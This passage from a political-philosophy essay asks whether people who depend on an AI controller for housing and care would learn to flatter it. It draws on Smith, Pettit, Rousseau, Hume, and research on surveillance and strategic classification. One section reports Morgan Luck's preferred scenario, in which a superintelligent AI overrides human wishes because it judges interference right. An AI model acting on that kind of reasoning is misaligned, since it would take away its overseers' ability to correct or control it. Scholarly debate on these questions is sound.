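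Having many dependants weakens a ruler's threats much less than his offers of reward. He can make only a few people ministers, but by punishing a few he can frighten everyone who might be next. Ordinary subjects therefore have good reason to avoid offending him but little reason to charm him.

### Many dependants or many suppliers

Large numbers can also free people in another way, which is easily confused with the first. Adam Smith, in *How the Commerce of the Towns Contributed to the Improvement of the Country*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), explained how trade ended the servile dependence of country people on great landowners. Before there was much to buy, a landowner with a large surplus could do little with it except feed people. He might maintain a thousand families, who all had to obey him because they had nothing to give in return. Once merchants offered him luxuries,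 he spent his surplus on those instead. His spending still supported as many people as before, or more, but it provided perhaps a hundredth or a thousandth of each one's living. A tradesman with "a hundred or a thousand different customers" was somewhat obliged to all of them but didn't depend absolutely on any one.

The formula for the gain from pleasing gives the same result. Suppose a tradesman's living is worth 100 to him and comes equally from 100 customers, so each customer is worth 1. If the effort and loss of pride in flattering one customer are as bad for him as losing 5, it is never worth doing, even if the customer is certain to notice and respond. If the whole 100 comes from one landowner, flattery may well be worthwhile.

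Smith's tradesman is free because he has many customers. The landowner also dealt with a thousand families, but that didn't make any of them less dependent, since each had only one landowner. A population that gets its income, medical care and housing from a single controller is in the families' position, however large it is. People would be closer to the tradesman's position if several independent companies offered comparable AI systems and anyone could switch between them. Even then, an agreement among the companies, or a government with power over all of them, would remove this advantage.

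Generosity does not solve this problem either, and Smith saw it as a sign of the problem. In parts of the Scottish Highlands, tenants paid a sheep or a few shillings a year for land that fed a family. They were "tenants at will", whom the landowner could evict whenever he liked, and Smith considered them as dependent as household servants. When landowners wanted more money for luxuries, they raised the rents. The tenants agreed in return for long leases, which made them more independent. People who live on a free allowance from the owner of automated factories would be like the tenants before they had leases, but with no rent to bargain with.

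Smith describes obedience, though, and says little about whether dependants tried to charm their landlords. His landowners wanted followers who would fight. One Highland gentleman, whose rents never exceeded £500 a year, took 800 of his own people with him into the rebellion of 1745. A thousand families dependent on one man clearly did as he told them, but their obedience doesn't show whether they also fawned on him.

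### Wishes about everyone and wishes about someone

Pettit raised a doubt about distant rulers in a footnote to a 2011 article on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Berlin had argued that a prisoner cannot make himself free by ceasing to want to leave. Pettit argues that the prisoner cannot do so by charming the jailer either, since he would still depend on the jailer's goodwill. But he adds in the footnote that people do not depend, in the relevant sense, on the will of someone who has no wishes about what they should do.

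A ruler of millions can have wishes about everybody without having any about a particular person. If a king wants nobody to criticise him, that wish covers what a baker says, even if the king doesn't know the baker exists. Large numbers therefore rarely remove a ruler's wishes altogether, and they leave in place the ones about loyalty and obedience. The king has no opinion on whether the baker should move to the coast, but if that were enough to satisfy Pettit's condition, most subjects of most kings would have escaped dependence simply because the king had never heard of them. He may also form an opinion later, and since Pettit counts unused power as domination, it is hard to see why the baker would be free from domination until then.

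Hindriks (2017), in *Freedom under an Indifferent Dictator*, goes further and argues that indifference can restrict freedom. He holds that a constraint restricts freedom whenever some agent is morally responsible for it, whether or not the agent intended it, because restricting people through indifference is disrespectful in the same way as restricting them through ill will. If a ruler flooded a valley for a reservoir without considering the villagers, Hindriks would presumably say that the ruler had made them less free.

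The caution has more force when applied to character. Nobody gains by pleasing a ruler who does not care what they do. But the villagers have a strong reason to try to make him care, and they are likely to praise him heavily when they petition him.

### Who flattered, and whether they meant it

Whole countries have appeared to worship a distant ruler, so being one of many does not completely protect people from the pressure to flatter. But much of the best-documented flattery came from people close to the ruler.

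The political scientist Xavier Márquez took the term "flattery inflation" from the historian Aloys Winterling's biography of the emperor Caligula. *Flattery Inflation* (2011) explains that the first Roman emperors had far more money and soldiers than any senator, but were officially only the first among citizens and needed the 600 or so senators to command legions and govern provinces. A senator could hope for an office or a good marriage by proposing an extravagant honour for the emperor, and the others could not safely vote against it. Hundreds of senators crowded into the emperor's house each morning to pose as his friends. Since they all praised him, praise no longer showed who was loyal, and the next compliment had to be bigger. Tiberius apparently detested the flattery, but banning certain honours did little to stop it.

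These flatterers were few, rich and close to power. They had offices to gain and much to fear, because senators also denounced each other for treason, which was punished by death and the loss of the family's property. By Márquez's account, they flattered regardless of what they privately felt, and the humiliation helped bring about Caligula's downfall. Their flattery looks more like public behaviour than servile character. But within 100 to 150 years, the Roman elite was prostrating itself before emperors, which its ancestors had apparently found abhorrent. Perhaps deference had become a habit that parents passed on to their children, as the argument from marriage would predict. Or later emperors may have been strong enough to insist on it.

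Modern examples also come largely from people near the top. The Australian magazine Inside Story applied Márquez's idea to a cabinet meeting at which Steve Witkoff, Donald Trump's Middle East envoy, called Trump "the single finest candidate" in the history of the Nobel Peace Prize. An American official who withholds praise risks dismissal, not execution, so such flattery does not require a ruler with unlimited power. Victoria University of Wellington's *cult of personality*, an account of Márquez's research, adds that dictators survive partly because some people willingly overlook their failings and others are too scared to mention them. Outsiders cannot easily tell these groups apart.

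Two studies of Chinese provincial leaders measured flattery by counting how often their official newspapers repeated a national leader's slogans. Victor Shih's 2008 article *"Nauseating" Displays of Loyalty* covered 22 provinces from 2000 to 2004. Shih found that newspapers in provinces run by protégés of Jiang Zemin, who led the Communist Party until 2002, echoed his "Three Represents" campaign more than those in other provinces did. He argued that such praise was believable because it hurt the official's standing with others. The party had discouraged personality cults since Mao's death, so an official who grovelled in print lost his colleagues' respect, and rival factions were unlikely to take him in if his patron lost power.

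Zeng's *Changing Manners of Displaying Loyalties through Ideological Campaigns in post-Deng China* reports the opposite for 2005 to 2012, based on every province except Shandong. Protégés of the new leader, Hu Jintao, echoed his main slogan less than officials with weaker ties to him. Zeng suggests that known followers had other ways to show loyalty, such as voting with their patron in the Central Committee or protecting his family's business interests. Praising the slogan was one of the few ways an official without connections could get noticed. Hu was also more secure than Jiang had been, and had less need to check on his allies.

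So being close to a ruler does not always make people flatter him more. Under Hu, the keenest flatterers were ambitious people who were not yet close to him. But everyone in both studies held high office and could hope that somebody in Beijing would notice. Neither study could show how the praise affected the officials responsible for it, because newspapers show only the published praise.

Ordinary people do join in praising a ruler when somebody makes them. Lisa Wedeen's *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999) describes Syria under Hafiz al-Assad, president from 1971 until 2000. Official rhetoric credited Assad with every talent, and even called him the country's "premier pharmacist". Citizens hung up his portrait, marched in his honour and repeated the slogans, though they told jokes about it in private. Wedeen concluded that few of them believed any of it, and that the regime needed them only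 to act *as if* they revered him. Making people repeat obvious nonsense in public showed them who was in charge, and it made each of them a participant.

In one story in the book, an officer ordered his soldiers to recount their dreams. All but one gave the expected answer and described glorious visions of the president. The other answered with an obscene insult and was punished for it. Assad never had to hear about any of them, because for the cult to work, it was enough that their own officer could see them.

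In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran explained how this can spread through a whole society. He calls it preference falsification, which is misstating what one wants because of social pressure. In his account, people deciding what to say in public weigh what their words might achieve, how others will treat them for it, and the satisfaction of being honest. In a large population, one person's words achieve almost nothing, so only the other two considerations matter. Large numbers can therefore make insincerity more attractive. Even without pressure from the ruler, neighbours and colleagues who are themselves pretending may punish anyone who stops, in order to look loyal.

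Kuran used this to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including the participants. People had hidden their discontent from one another, and once enough of them showed it, regimes that had seemed secure for decades fell within months. If forty years of marching and applauding had made people servile, they should have found it harder to stop. Wedeen's jokes and Kuran's revolutions both suggest that mass flattery mostly changes what people do in public. Kuran thought it could also change private opinion in the long run, since people who never hear an argument in public may stop thinking of it. That would limit what people know, which is different from making them cunning and mean, as Wollstonecraft described.

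### An all-seeing ruler

Mill thought a good despot would have to be "all-seeing" to govern well. Such a ruler would need correct and detailed information about every branch of administration in every district, and Mill pointed out that a king has the same twenty-four hours in a day as the humblest labourer. Mill was writing only about supervising the government, and watching every subject's private life would take far longer.

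Rulers used to hire people to watch the subjects they could not watch themselves. By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had roughly 90,000 staff and nearly twice as many informants, or about one person watching for every sixty inhabitants. Some effects seem to have outlived the state. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared places on either side of internal East German borders, where the density of informants differed for administrative reasons. Where it had been higher, people trusted each other and public institutions less, even long after reunification. This is better evidence of lasting harm to character than anything in the studies of flattery, though the harm was suspicion rather than servility. It resembles the caution that Wollstonecraft saw in religious dissenters.

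Computers have begun to replace some of the watchers. In *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from Xinjiang, the region where China detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The app fed a central system that looked for suspicious behaviour, such as using too much electricity, avoiding the front door and not socialising with neighbours. According to an official bulletin leaked the same year, the system picked out 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and the authorities sent more than 15,000 of them to detention centres that they called schools. Officials still had to collect much of the information by going from house to house.

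Language models can take over more of that work, because they can read what people write and ask them questions. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of journeys by Uyghurs. The request shows what some officials want from the technology, though not that anybody built the system.

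AI systems can already hold personal conversations with very large numbers of people. In September 2026 OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. A person would need almost 2,300 years to talk to each of them for one minute. OpenAI does not control its users' food or housing, so the figure is evidence only of reach. A controller with power over people's vital interests could use the same technology to talk to all of them.

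That would bring back much of what Mill thought peculiar to marriage. Each person would again live under the master's eye, and might talk more often with the controller's system than with the neighbours. Dependants would also find it harder to combine against the controller. Mill remarked that rulers often buy off or terrify the leaders of political movements, and an AI system could find such leaders early and make each an offer designed for that person. The revolutions Kuran studied surprised the rulers as well as the ruled, because nobody knew what other people really thought. A controller with access to private conversations would know what the dependants thought, though they still would not know this about each other. The controller could also use a file on each person to make favours depend on individual conduct, so ordinary people would have something to gain from pleasing the controller.

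What dependants would learn depends on what the system is designed to detect. Police software in Xinjiang flagged deviance, and people can avoid being flagged by being inconspicuous, without having to charm anyone. A controller could use the same technology to rank people by enthusiasm and hand out housing accordingly, which would give them a reason to compete, as the Roman senators did.

Monitoring might also change people's character more than the old cults did. Syrians who applauded Assad in public could still laugh at him at home. If a system listens at home too, they have to keep pretending there, and pretending all day may be harder than coming to believe. Nobody has shown that constant monitoring makes people believe. They may instead invent code words or stop talking about politics, which would make them more guarded than servile.

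AI can watch a million people and write a report on each, but a human ruler doesn't have time to read them all. He can decide cases by a fixed rule, which leaves less room for charm, or let the system decide for him. An AI controller could consider everyone individually every day, so people would have reason to flatter it only if flattery had some effect on it.

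## A controller that flattery cannot move

Flattery might have no effect on an AI controller. The system could allot housing and medicine regardless of what anyone thought of it, as could a sufficiently cold person. Responsiveness would then be zero in the formula for the gain from pleasing. The best argument that this would not corrupt people's characters is in Rousseau's *Emile*, a book about raising a boy that was published a century before Mill's.

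### Dependence on people and dependence on things

In *Book Two* of *Emile* (1762), his treatise on education, Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguished dependence on things, which comes from nature, from dependence on men, which comes from society. Dependence on things "does no harm to freedom and engenders no vices". Dependence on men engenders all of them, and through it "master and slave become mutually corrupted". A farmer depends on rain as much as a wife ever depended on her husband, but nobody becomes sly from living under a dry sky. (Farmers do pray for rain, but only when they suppose that somebody is sending it.)

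Rousseau thought that adults taught children these vices by giving in to their demands. A child who gets something by crying learns to cry for it and to doubt that anyone would have given it to him out of kindness. The children of the rich learn polite phrases as "magic words" that make other people obey. If adults back their orders with threats and bribes, children learn to lie "in order to extort rewards or escape punishment". Thirty years later, Wollstonecraft gave much the same account of wives. She knew *Emile* well and attacked it at length because, in its last book, Rousseau raises a girl, Sophie, to please Emile, after raising him to please nobody.

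Rousseau's remedy was for the adult to behave as much like a thing as possible. If the tutor means to grant a request, he should do so the first time, without conditions. A refusal should be "a wall of bronze", against which the child may wear himself out five or six times before he stops trying. Rousseau observed that no child rebels against "There is none left" unless he thinks it is a lie, because people bear necessity patiently but resent ill will. The worst upbringing leaves a child "constantly disputing whether you or he is master". Rousseau wanted the same for whole countries, arguing that if laws were as inflexible as the laws of nature, dependence on men would turn back into dependence on things.

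An AI controller could follow this advice better than any tutor. Tutors get tired, and most parents have given in to repeated pleading, but a machine could refuse the millionth person exactly as it refused the first. If Rousseau was right, people would soon stop pleading with it and treat its decisions as unchangeable, like the weather. With nobody's moods to study, they would never form the habits that Wollstonecraft and Mill described. Much of this is convincing.

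### The tutor arranges the necessity

But Emile's tutor is a man, and he decides what the boy will find necessary. Rousseau said openly that a child does not know where the possible ends and the impossible begins, so his tutor can widen or narrow those limits "at will" and make him "supple and docile" without ever giving an order. (Docility may be a harm in itself, even in someone who flatters nobody.) Rousseau wanted the boy to know that he was weak, that his tutor was strong, and that he was therefore at the tutor's "mercy", but to have no idea that the tutor claimed any authority over him.

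The method therefore depends on concealment. "There is none left" stops the boy's pleading only while he believes it, and the tutor may have plenty left. Pettit counts misrepresenting an option as interference, so a tutor who lies about what is left protects the boy's character by interfering with his choices. A controller could do the same by telling applicants that there were no flats while it held some back. They would probably accept the refusal more patiently and flatter the controller less, until someone discovered the lie.

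Rousseau's advice about crying reveals another problem. His tutor stays away while the child cries and comes as soon as he is quiet. Before long, Rousseau reported, the child calls the tutor by being silent or giving a single cry. Rousseau presented this as the end of a bad habit, which it is, but the boy has also learned to fetch his tutor by displaying self-command now that tears no longer work.

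Controllers that flattery cannot move can thus differ a good deal from one another.

| Controller | Free to decide as it likes? | Gain from praise | Where a dependant's effort goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formula that nobody can override | No | None | Meeting the formula's conditions |
| A ruler who ignores praise and decides on other grounds | Yes | None | Argument, evidence, perhaps a sad story |
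| A ruler who ignores praise and rewards some chosen conduct | Yes | None | Producing that conduct, or the look of it |

A formula that nobody could override would be close to Rousseau's ideal of law, because nobody would have discretion under it. But most formulas have an author who can rewrite them. If an AI system strictly follows its owner's rules, the owner is the controller, and people who cannot charm the system have a reason to try to charm the owner instead, though they may not be able to reach the owner.

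A ruler who ignores praise but decides freely may still listen to people to learn who is ill, who has children and who works hard. His dependants would then have the same reason to exaggerate as Milgrom and Roberts's office workers, who slanted the information they gave their managers. He could remove this temptation entirely only by ignoring everything that dependants can affect or misreport, for instance by drawing lots, and few people would want a hospital run that way.

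### Toadying one's way to freedom

Pettit's point that a prisoner cannot free himself by charming the jailer is part of a longer argument about what freedom is. It begins with the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who held that an obstacle makes people less free only if it blocks something they want to do. On that view, Berlin's prisoner would free himself by ceasing to want to leave, an objection that Pettit (2024) calls devastating in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) reports that some philosophers accept this conclusion and regard a perfectly contented slave as free. Berlin rejected it, picturing free choice as requiring every door to be open, including those the person has no wish to use.

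In his 2011 article on Berlin, Pettit used the same kind of objection against Berlin himself. It goes roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that people are free in a choice whenever nobody interferes with any of their options.
2. A doorkeeper has the power to shut one of the doors and means to do so. The person who wants to choose is not free.
3. The person flatters the doorkeeper, who relents and leaves all the doors open. The doorkeeper has as much power as before.
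4. By the supposition, the person is now free, and became free by flattery.
5. But nobody can become free by toadying to someone who keeps power over them. The supposition must be false, and freedom requires that there be no such doorkeeper.

The argument depends on the first sentence of its last step. A defender of Berlin could reply that charming a jailer into opening the cell is degrading but does get the prisoner out. Pettit would answer that the prisoner has gained permission, which the jailer can withdraw, though he would agree that a prisoner who then escapes the jailer's power altogether is free. Many readers will find Pettit's answer right, but those who don't already think that permission falls short of freedom are unlikely to be persuaded, because the last step comes close to assuming it.

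The ingratiation argument also requires a doorkeeper whom flattery can influence. If flattery has no effect on him, nobody can gain anything by it, and the argument's third step never happens. If he is certain to leave every door open whatever anyone does, nobody needs to flatter him. By itself, the argument does not show that people are unfree under either doorkeeper.

Pettit thinks that they are dominated, for the same reason that the worker with an indulgent employer is. In the 2024 chapter, he applies this even to husbands and employers who wish they did not have the power. *Domination and Subordination* separates two causes for concern. One is the chance that somebody will interfere, which matters more as the chance grows. The other is that somebody has the power to interfere, which remains a concern however small the chance. With a doorkeeper who is certain to be kind, only the concern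 about his power is left. So domination can remain even when there is no motive to flatter, as it did in the housing lottery.

Pettit's test for freedom is whether people can look others in the eye "without good reason for fear or deference" that comes from the others' power to interfere. Nobody has a good reason to defer to a controller that ignores deference, and if it is also certain never to harm anyone, they have little reason to fear it. They would then seem to pass the test, even though Pettit's definition counts them as dominated. He could reply that living within reach of such power is always a reason to worry. That may be true, but it is a much weaker reason than a wife had for watching her husband's moods. The test suits husbands and employers because people with that sort of power usually care how others treat them.

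### The gentle giant

The Cambridge philosopher Matthew Kramer thinks that power reduces freedom only when its holder will probably use it. *Domination and Freedom* (Boccacci, 2023) retells his best-known example, from a 2003 book. A giant born in a village is clever and strong enough to subject all the other villagers to her will, but she loathes the idea and goes to live in far-off hills to avoid meeting them. The chance that she will ever restrain anybody is effectively zero, and Kramer finds it hard to believe that she makes the villagers unfree.

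Pettit distinguishes having power now from possibly coming to have it. The giant the villagers worry about already exists and could flatten the village this afternoon if she chose. That is a fair answer as far as the definition of domination goes, though it may not make anyone more worried about her.

Much of the example's appeal comes from the fact that the giant lives in the hills and controls nothing the villagers need. A controller of powerful AI would be more like a giant who stayed in the village and ran the only mill, so people had to deal with her to get bread. Kramer can stipulate that the giant will never interfere, but her neighbours would have to infer this from her behaviour, and a patient tyrant might behave the same way for years. While they were unsure, some of them would probably try to win her favour with gifts.

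Kramer and Ian Carter, a philosopher at the University of Pavia, also argue that nobody needs Pettit's definition to explain why an ordinary slave with a kind master is unfree. They measure what they call overall freedom, which depends on the combinations of things a person can do together. A highwayman who demands "your money or your life" lets his victim keep either one but not both. In *Freedom and the Rule of Law* (2010), Kramer applies this to domination. People can disobey a master, or they can do the things he would stop them from doing as a punishment, but they cannot do both. Kramer thinks the master's disposition to punish is enough, even if he has not punished anybody yet. A slave who has to keep her master pleased therefore already can't both speak her mind and be left alone.

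Carter adds the risk of future interference. *Freedom and Actual Interference* (Goldwater 2020) quotes him as holding that, other things being equal, people under domination are always more likely to suffer constraints. Carter regards this as an empirical fact about masters, not part of the meaning of "domination".

Suppose a tenant can criticise the controller or keep quiet, and can keep her flat or give it up, which makes four combinations. A touchy controller that evicts critics removes one of them, criticising and keeping the flat. A controller that cares about neither praise nor criticism removes none, so by this count its tenant has lost little or no freedom, except through the risk that the controller will change. Kramer's actual method is far more elaborate, but its results point in the same direction. Pettit would say that both tenants are dominated.

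Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, asked whether the two camps describe one phenomenon or two that usually occur together. The case of a controller indifferent to flattery suggests there are two. Overall freedom shrinks when people must ingratiate themselves to avoid a penalty, so it roughly tracks the pressure on their characters. Domination is about whose will they depend on. Under such a controller, a population could do well by one measure and badly by the other, which rarely happens under ordinary human masters.

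Boccacci points out that the reply from overall freedom depends on facts, which may favour the master. If Mussolini did make the trains run on time, some Italians may have been able to do more under him than after his fall. A slave whose master gives her plenty to live on and rarely asks for anything may be able to do more than she could as a free but destitute woman. Boccacci thinks it must be wrong to say that domination does no harm to such people's freedom, and proposes that it makes their freedom less valuable even when it does not reduce the amount. A generous AI controller would raise the same difficulty on a huge scale, because people with free housing, medicine and travel could do many things together.

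Goldwater tries to avoid the difficulty by widening the meaning of interference. A prison wall confines a prisoner even if he never pushes against it. Goldwater argues that slavery likewise interferes with slaves all the time, so a slave cannot have a master who does not interfere. This seems right about a controller that has locked the exits, since the locks also confine people who never try to leave. It helps less with a controller that could lock the exits but has not.

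### Whether people give up

Real people would have to find out that flattery is useless, although philosophers can stipulate that everyone already knows it. Rousseau expected a child to need five or six attempts to find out.

An experiment gives him some support. In *Some Conditions Affecting the Use of Ingratiation to Influence Performance Evaluation* (1965), the psychologists Edward Jones, Kenneth Gergen, Peter Gumpert and John Thibaut put students under a supervisor who would judge their work. Some students believed he was free to use his own judgement, and others believed he had settled the standards beforehand and could not depart from them. The researchers also varied whether he seemed to care more about getting on with people or about getting results. The students then had a chance to give their opinions, already knowing his. They shifted towards his views mainly when he seemed to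 value getting on with people and they believed he was free to use his own judgement, since they had little to gain by agreeing with him if his standards were fixed.

The students evidently responded to the supervisor's discretion and to what he liked, much as the formula predicts. But they learned from an experimenter that he could not be influenced, and they could see no reason for the experimenter to mislead them. A population would have only the controller's word, which is weak evidence because vain rulers also like people to think they despise flattery. Tiberius apparently did despise it, and the senators flattered him anyway. The students also had very little at stake, and the experiment lasted an afternoon at most.

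Flattery may survive even when it achieves little. In *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, Gordon (1996) pooled the research and found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people rated someone's performance and a significantly stronger effect on how much they liked that person. The results also varied with the tactic, how transparent it was, and whether people aimed it at a superior, an equal or a subordinate. In the formula's terms, responsiveness is above zero in ordinary human life but fairly low for the decisions that matter most to the flatterer.

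The gap between liking and ratings could mislead flatterers about how well they are doing, because they see the smile straight away but may never learn whether the flattery affected their pay. An AI system that answers every compliment warmly might mislead people in the same way, even if the part that allots the flats never receives the compliment.

Chance may also keep flattery going. In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner put hungry pigeons in cages where food arrived at regular intervals whatever they did. Six of the eight developed clear rituals, such as turning anticlockwise round the cage or thrusting their head into an upper corner. Skinner thought each bird was repeating whatever it had happened to be doing when the food came. Later researchers disputed this, arguing that some of the movements were what pigeons do when they expect to be fed. People are better than pigeons at working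 out what causes what, but gambling suggests they are not always much better. If a controller grants half of all applications for reasons that applicants cannot see, half of those who enclosed a grateful letter will get what they asked for, and some will recommend the letter to their friends.

Emile's lesson was easier to learn than theirs would be. His tutor refused at once and always in the same way, and the boy could try again a minute later. A household that applies for a flat every five years would need at least twenty years to make Rousseau's five attempts. It would learn faster by comparing notes with other households, provided the controller let people see one another's applications and results. Publishing these could also spare an unmovable controller many futile attempts at flattery.

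### Praise for a perfect being

People have long believed in a ruler, God, whom flattery supposedly cannot move. In *Freedom, AI and God*, the philosopher Morgan Luck (2024) answers Sparrow's claim that a friendly superintelligence would still be a master by asking whether Sparrow's reasons would also count against the existence of God. He borrows Richard Swinburne's minimal idea of God as an agent who can do anything, knows everything, and is free of all irrational influences, and who therefore always does what is best.

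Luck finds that Sparrow's argument would also apply to God, since people could neither overthrow God nor look him in the eye as equals. So anyone who accepts the argument should hope that God does not exist. Luck thinks that people who cannot accept this conclusion should question whether they want to be completely free.

Luck supports this with two imagined futures. In both, superintelligent AI makes humanity rich, people become decadent, and they decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In the first, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, which Luck prefers, the AI can act against human interests and stops them. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as is compatible with a dominator that interferes only when interfering is right. He notes that parents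 already have this kind of power over children, but concedes that adults are not vulnerable in the way that children are.

Sparrow doubted that a machine with built-in limits on what it could want would be a genuine agent. Luck replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. This makes it more plausible that a superintelligence could be unable to want to harm people. Sparrow thought people would be free only if that were so.

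But Luck does not deny that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, only that this must be bad. He is not confident that any real AI would be the right kind of dominator. The people under its control would be even less able to judge this than he is, and they would have no remedy if they judged wrongly. Luck addresses whether the arrangement is acceptable and leaves open how living under it would affect people.

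Luck's comparison is useful here beyond the purpose he made it for. Compliments could not sway a being free of all irrational influences, but David Hume thought people who believed in such a being offered them anyway. In *The Natural History of Religion* (1757), he wrote that worshippers suppose their god to be "pleased, like themselves, with praise and flattery", and so exaggerate freely. As their fears grow, each tries to outdo the last with grander titles, until they reach infinity. The Roman senators escalated their flattery in much the same way, but they had an emperor in front of them who could reward or kill them.

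Hume also described how this affected the worshippers. He thought that people who imagine gods only a little above themselves are at ease with them and may even try to rival them, which encourages them to be brave and active. Belief in an infinitely superior god, when joined with superstitious terror, sinks the mind into "the lowest submission and abasement". Believers who think their god can see into their hearts dare not disapprove of him even in private, and "all must be applause", though Hume thought they had no evidence that anybody was listening.

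A plain statement of what the controller wants might not help. Hume imagined a religion that declared, in daily sermons, that only good morals could win God's favour. He predicted that people would treat attending the sermons as what mattered. He thought they see good conduct as something they owe their families and neighbours anyway, whereas a fast or a pilgrimage has no other purpose and so feels like a service to God. People who heard every day that the controller rewarded only honest work might likewise look for something extra to offer it.

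Hume was hostile to religion and had no data. People also praise God out of gratitude or love, or because they like to sing together, and many theologians have taught that praise changes the worshipper and not God. Worshippers also rarely get an answer that could correct them, whereas a controller would issue decisions every day. Yet Hume's observation that people attribute their own tastes to minds they cannot inspect applies well to AI. People did this even with thunder, and it is probably easier to do with AI systems because they talk.

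### From praise to scores

Even if people eventually learn that praise is useless, they will still need somewhere to live and will try to discover what the controller does reward. Website owners have been doing this with search engines for decades. Google ranked pages partly by how many other pages linked to them, and people soon began buying and selling links.

Computer scientists study this behaviour under the name of strategic classification, after a 2016 paper of that title by Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters. In their model, an institution publishes a rule for sorting people by their observable features, such as income or exam results. Each person then decides whether to change those features. Someone with features *x* moves to the features *y* that give the largest value of

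benefit of the decision at *y* − cost of changing from *x* to *y*.

With a simple pass mark, people who already pass do nothing, and people far below the mark give up because changing would take more effort than passing is worth to them. People just below the mark make only the least effort needed to reach it.

In a hypothetical example, a controller gives travel permits, worth 100 to each resident, to people whose phones record 10,000 steps a day, which it treats as a sign of health. One resident averages 7,000. Writing the controller a poem would take effort valued at 5 and gain her nothing. Walking another 3,000 steps would take effort valued at 40 and leave her 60 better off. Fastening the phone to her dog would take effort valued at 10 and leave her 90 better off, so she does that.

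Researchers distinguish gaming, which changes only the measurement, from improvement, which changes what the measurement is supposed to indicate. Walking would have been improvement, because it would have made the resident healthier. The same rule can encourage either one, depending on which is easier.

A controller that notices the dogs may raise the mark to 13,000 steps. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019), by Smitha Milli, John Miller, Anca Dragan and Moritz Hardt, found that this response protects the institution's accuracy but burdens honest people who already qualified. A healthy man who walks 11,000 steps a day now has to walk 2,000 more. The burden can also fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, who often find it harder to change what is being measured.

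The controller could instead replace the step count with a supervised fitness test. If cheating on the test would cost the resident 150 and getting fit would cost her 60, she will get fit. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2019), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan worked out when an institution can get people to put effort into improvement. They showed that if any reasonable scoring rule can do it, a weighted sum of the measurements can too. Knowing what to measure is harder. Miller, Milli and Hardt proved in 2020 that designing a rule to encourage improvement always involves working out what causes what. The controller has to know, for example, that exercise makes people healthy but a high step count on their phone does not.

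These results are theorems about rational people with known costs, and they do not show how gaming affects anyone's character, though people who know that AI is assessing them do seem to change how they present themselves. The resident with the dog is cunning, but she isn't servile. She can despise the controller, laugh about it with her neighbours and tell them which collar works best. Her behaviour is much closer to the "little contrivances" that Wollstonecraft attributed to the dissenters than to the fawning Wollstonecraft saw in wives. If the controller has chosen its measure well, spending a lifetime trying to satisfy it might also make people fitter or better at their jobs, whereas a wife got no such benefit from learning to manage her husband's temper.

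This relatively happy outcome depends on the rule being public and fixed. A controller with discretion can change the rule at any time. People who have spent years on their fitness may then find that it prefers large families, so they have a reason to watch for hints about what it will want next. If it keeps its criteria secret to prevent gaming, they have to keep guessing what they are. They then study the controller much as a wife studied her husband, although it has no moods and takes no pleasure in the attention.

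Officials might also choose to reward praise, for example by having the controller allot housing according to how enthusiastic residents sound. If a language model scored their messages for gratitude, residents who had nothing to gain by flattering the old controller would now have a strong reason to flatter this one, even though the model would not enjoy the praise and the officials might never read it.

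## AI systems standing between the controller and the public

Few of a king's subjects had to please him. They dealt with magistrates, tax collectors or sergeants, who had moods, relatives and debts of their own. In Wedeen's story about the soldiers' dreams, the man worth pleasing was the officer in the room, not Assad. If AI systems take over such jobs, most dependants will no longer have these officials to please, and will have to direct any such efforts elsewhere.

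How AI affects the motive to please depends on what the AI does. It may apply rules that the controller has written. It may judge cases itself, with tendencies that the controller did not choose and may not know about. Or it may replace the officials, soldiers and workers whose cooperation a ruler used to need. A government could use AI in all these ways at once.

### When AI applies the controller's rules

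People cannot charm a system that only applies rules, and most will never reach its owner. They could more easily try to please someone who can grant exceptions or who supplies the facts it relies on, such as the doctor who certifies a disability.

Political scientists have some evidence of how officials' discretion affects the people they serve. Soss (1999), in *Lessons of Welfare*, compared clients of two American programmes. Aid to Families with Dependent Children paid poor families, mostly single mothers, whose caseworkers had a good deal of power over them. Social Security Disability Insurance paid disabled people who had worked, under more uniform rules. Soss argued that clients learn from a programme's design whether asserting themselves is wise or useful. The mothers tended to learn that speaking up was futile and risky, while the disability clients more often expected the agency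 to respond. Both groups took their own programme as evidence of how government works in general.

Wollstonecraft and Mill's character argument depends on behaviour learned under one master carrying over into the rest of life, but neither showed that it does. Soss found that beliefs, at least, carry over from the welfare office to politics. However, the mothers mostly learned to keep quiet, just as Wollstonecraft's dissenters had learned caution more than charm.

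The comparison does not isolate the effect of discretion. The disability clients had work records and probably met with less contempt, and either could have made them more confident. Caseworkers in the older family programme also did not have complete discretion. In the *New York University Law Review*, the legal scholar Matthew Diller described later welfare reform as a move away from rules and towards discretion for frontline staff, which implies that rules had counted for more before it. He added that central authorities steered this discretion by evaluating staff performance and trying to change office culture, so caseworkers still had superiors to satisfy.

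If Soss is right, replacing caseworkers with a system that applies published rules should make people less guarded. It would also free them from having to please many minor officials, including rude ones. But somebody would still have to deal with the cases the rules get wrong.

As an invented example, suppose that ten million people depend on such a system, 1% of them appeal each year, and ten officials hear the appeals. Each official then decides 10,000 cases a year, or 50 a day over 200 working days, with nearly ten minutes for each case in an eight-hour day. That is long enough to notice tears or a very respectful letter. Most of the population would have no reason to flatter anyone, but people whom the rules had failed would depend on the discretion of one of ten strangers, often with their homes at stake. People would also have much more reason to court those ten than any of the clerks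 the system replaced. The controller could avoid this by giving the appeals to AI too, but then the AI would have to use judgement.

### Guessing what an AI judge likes

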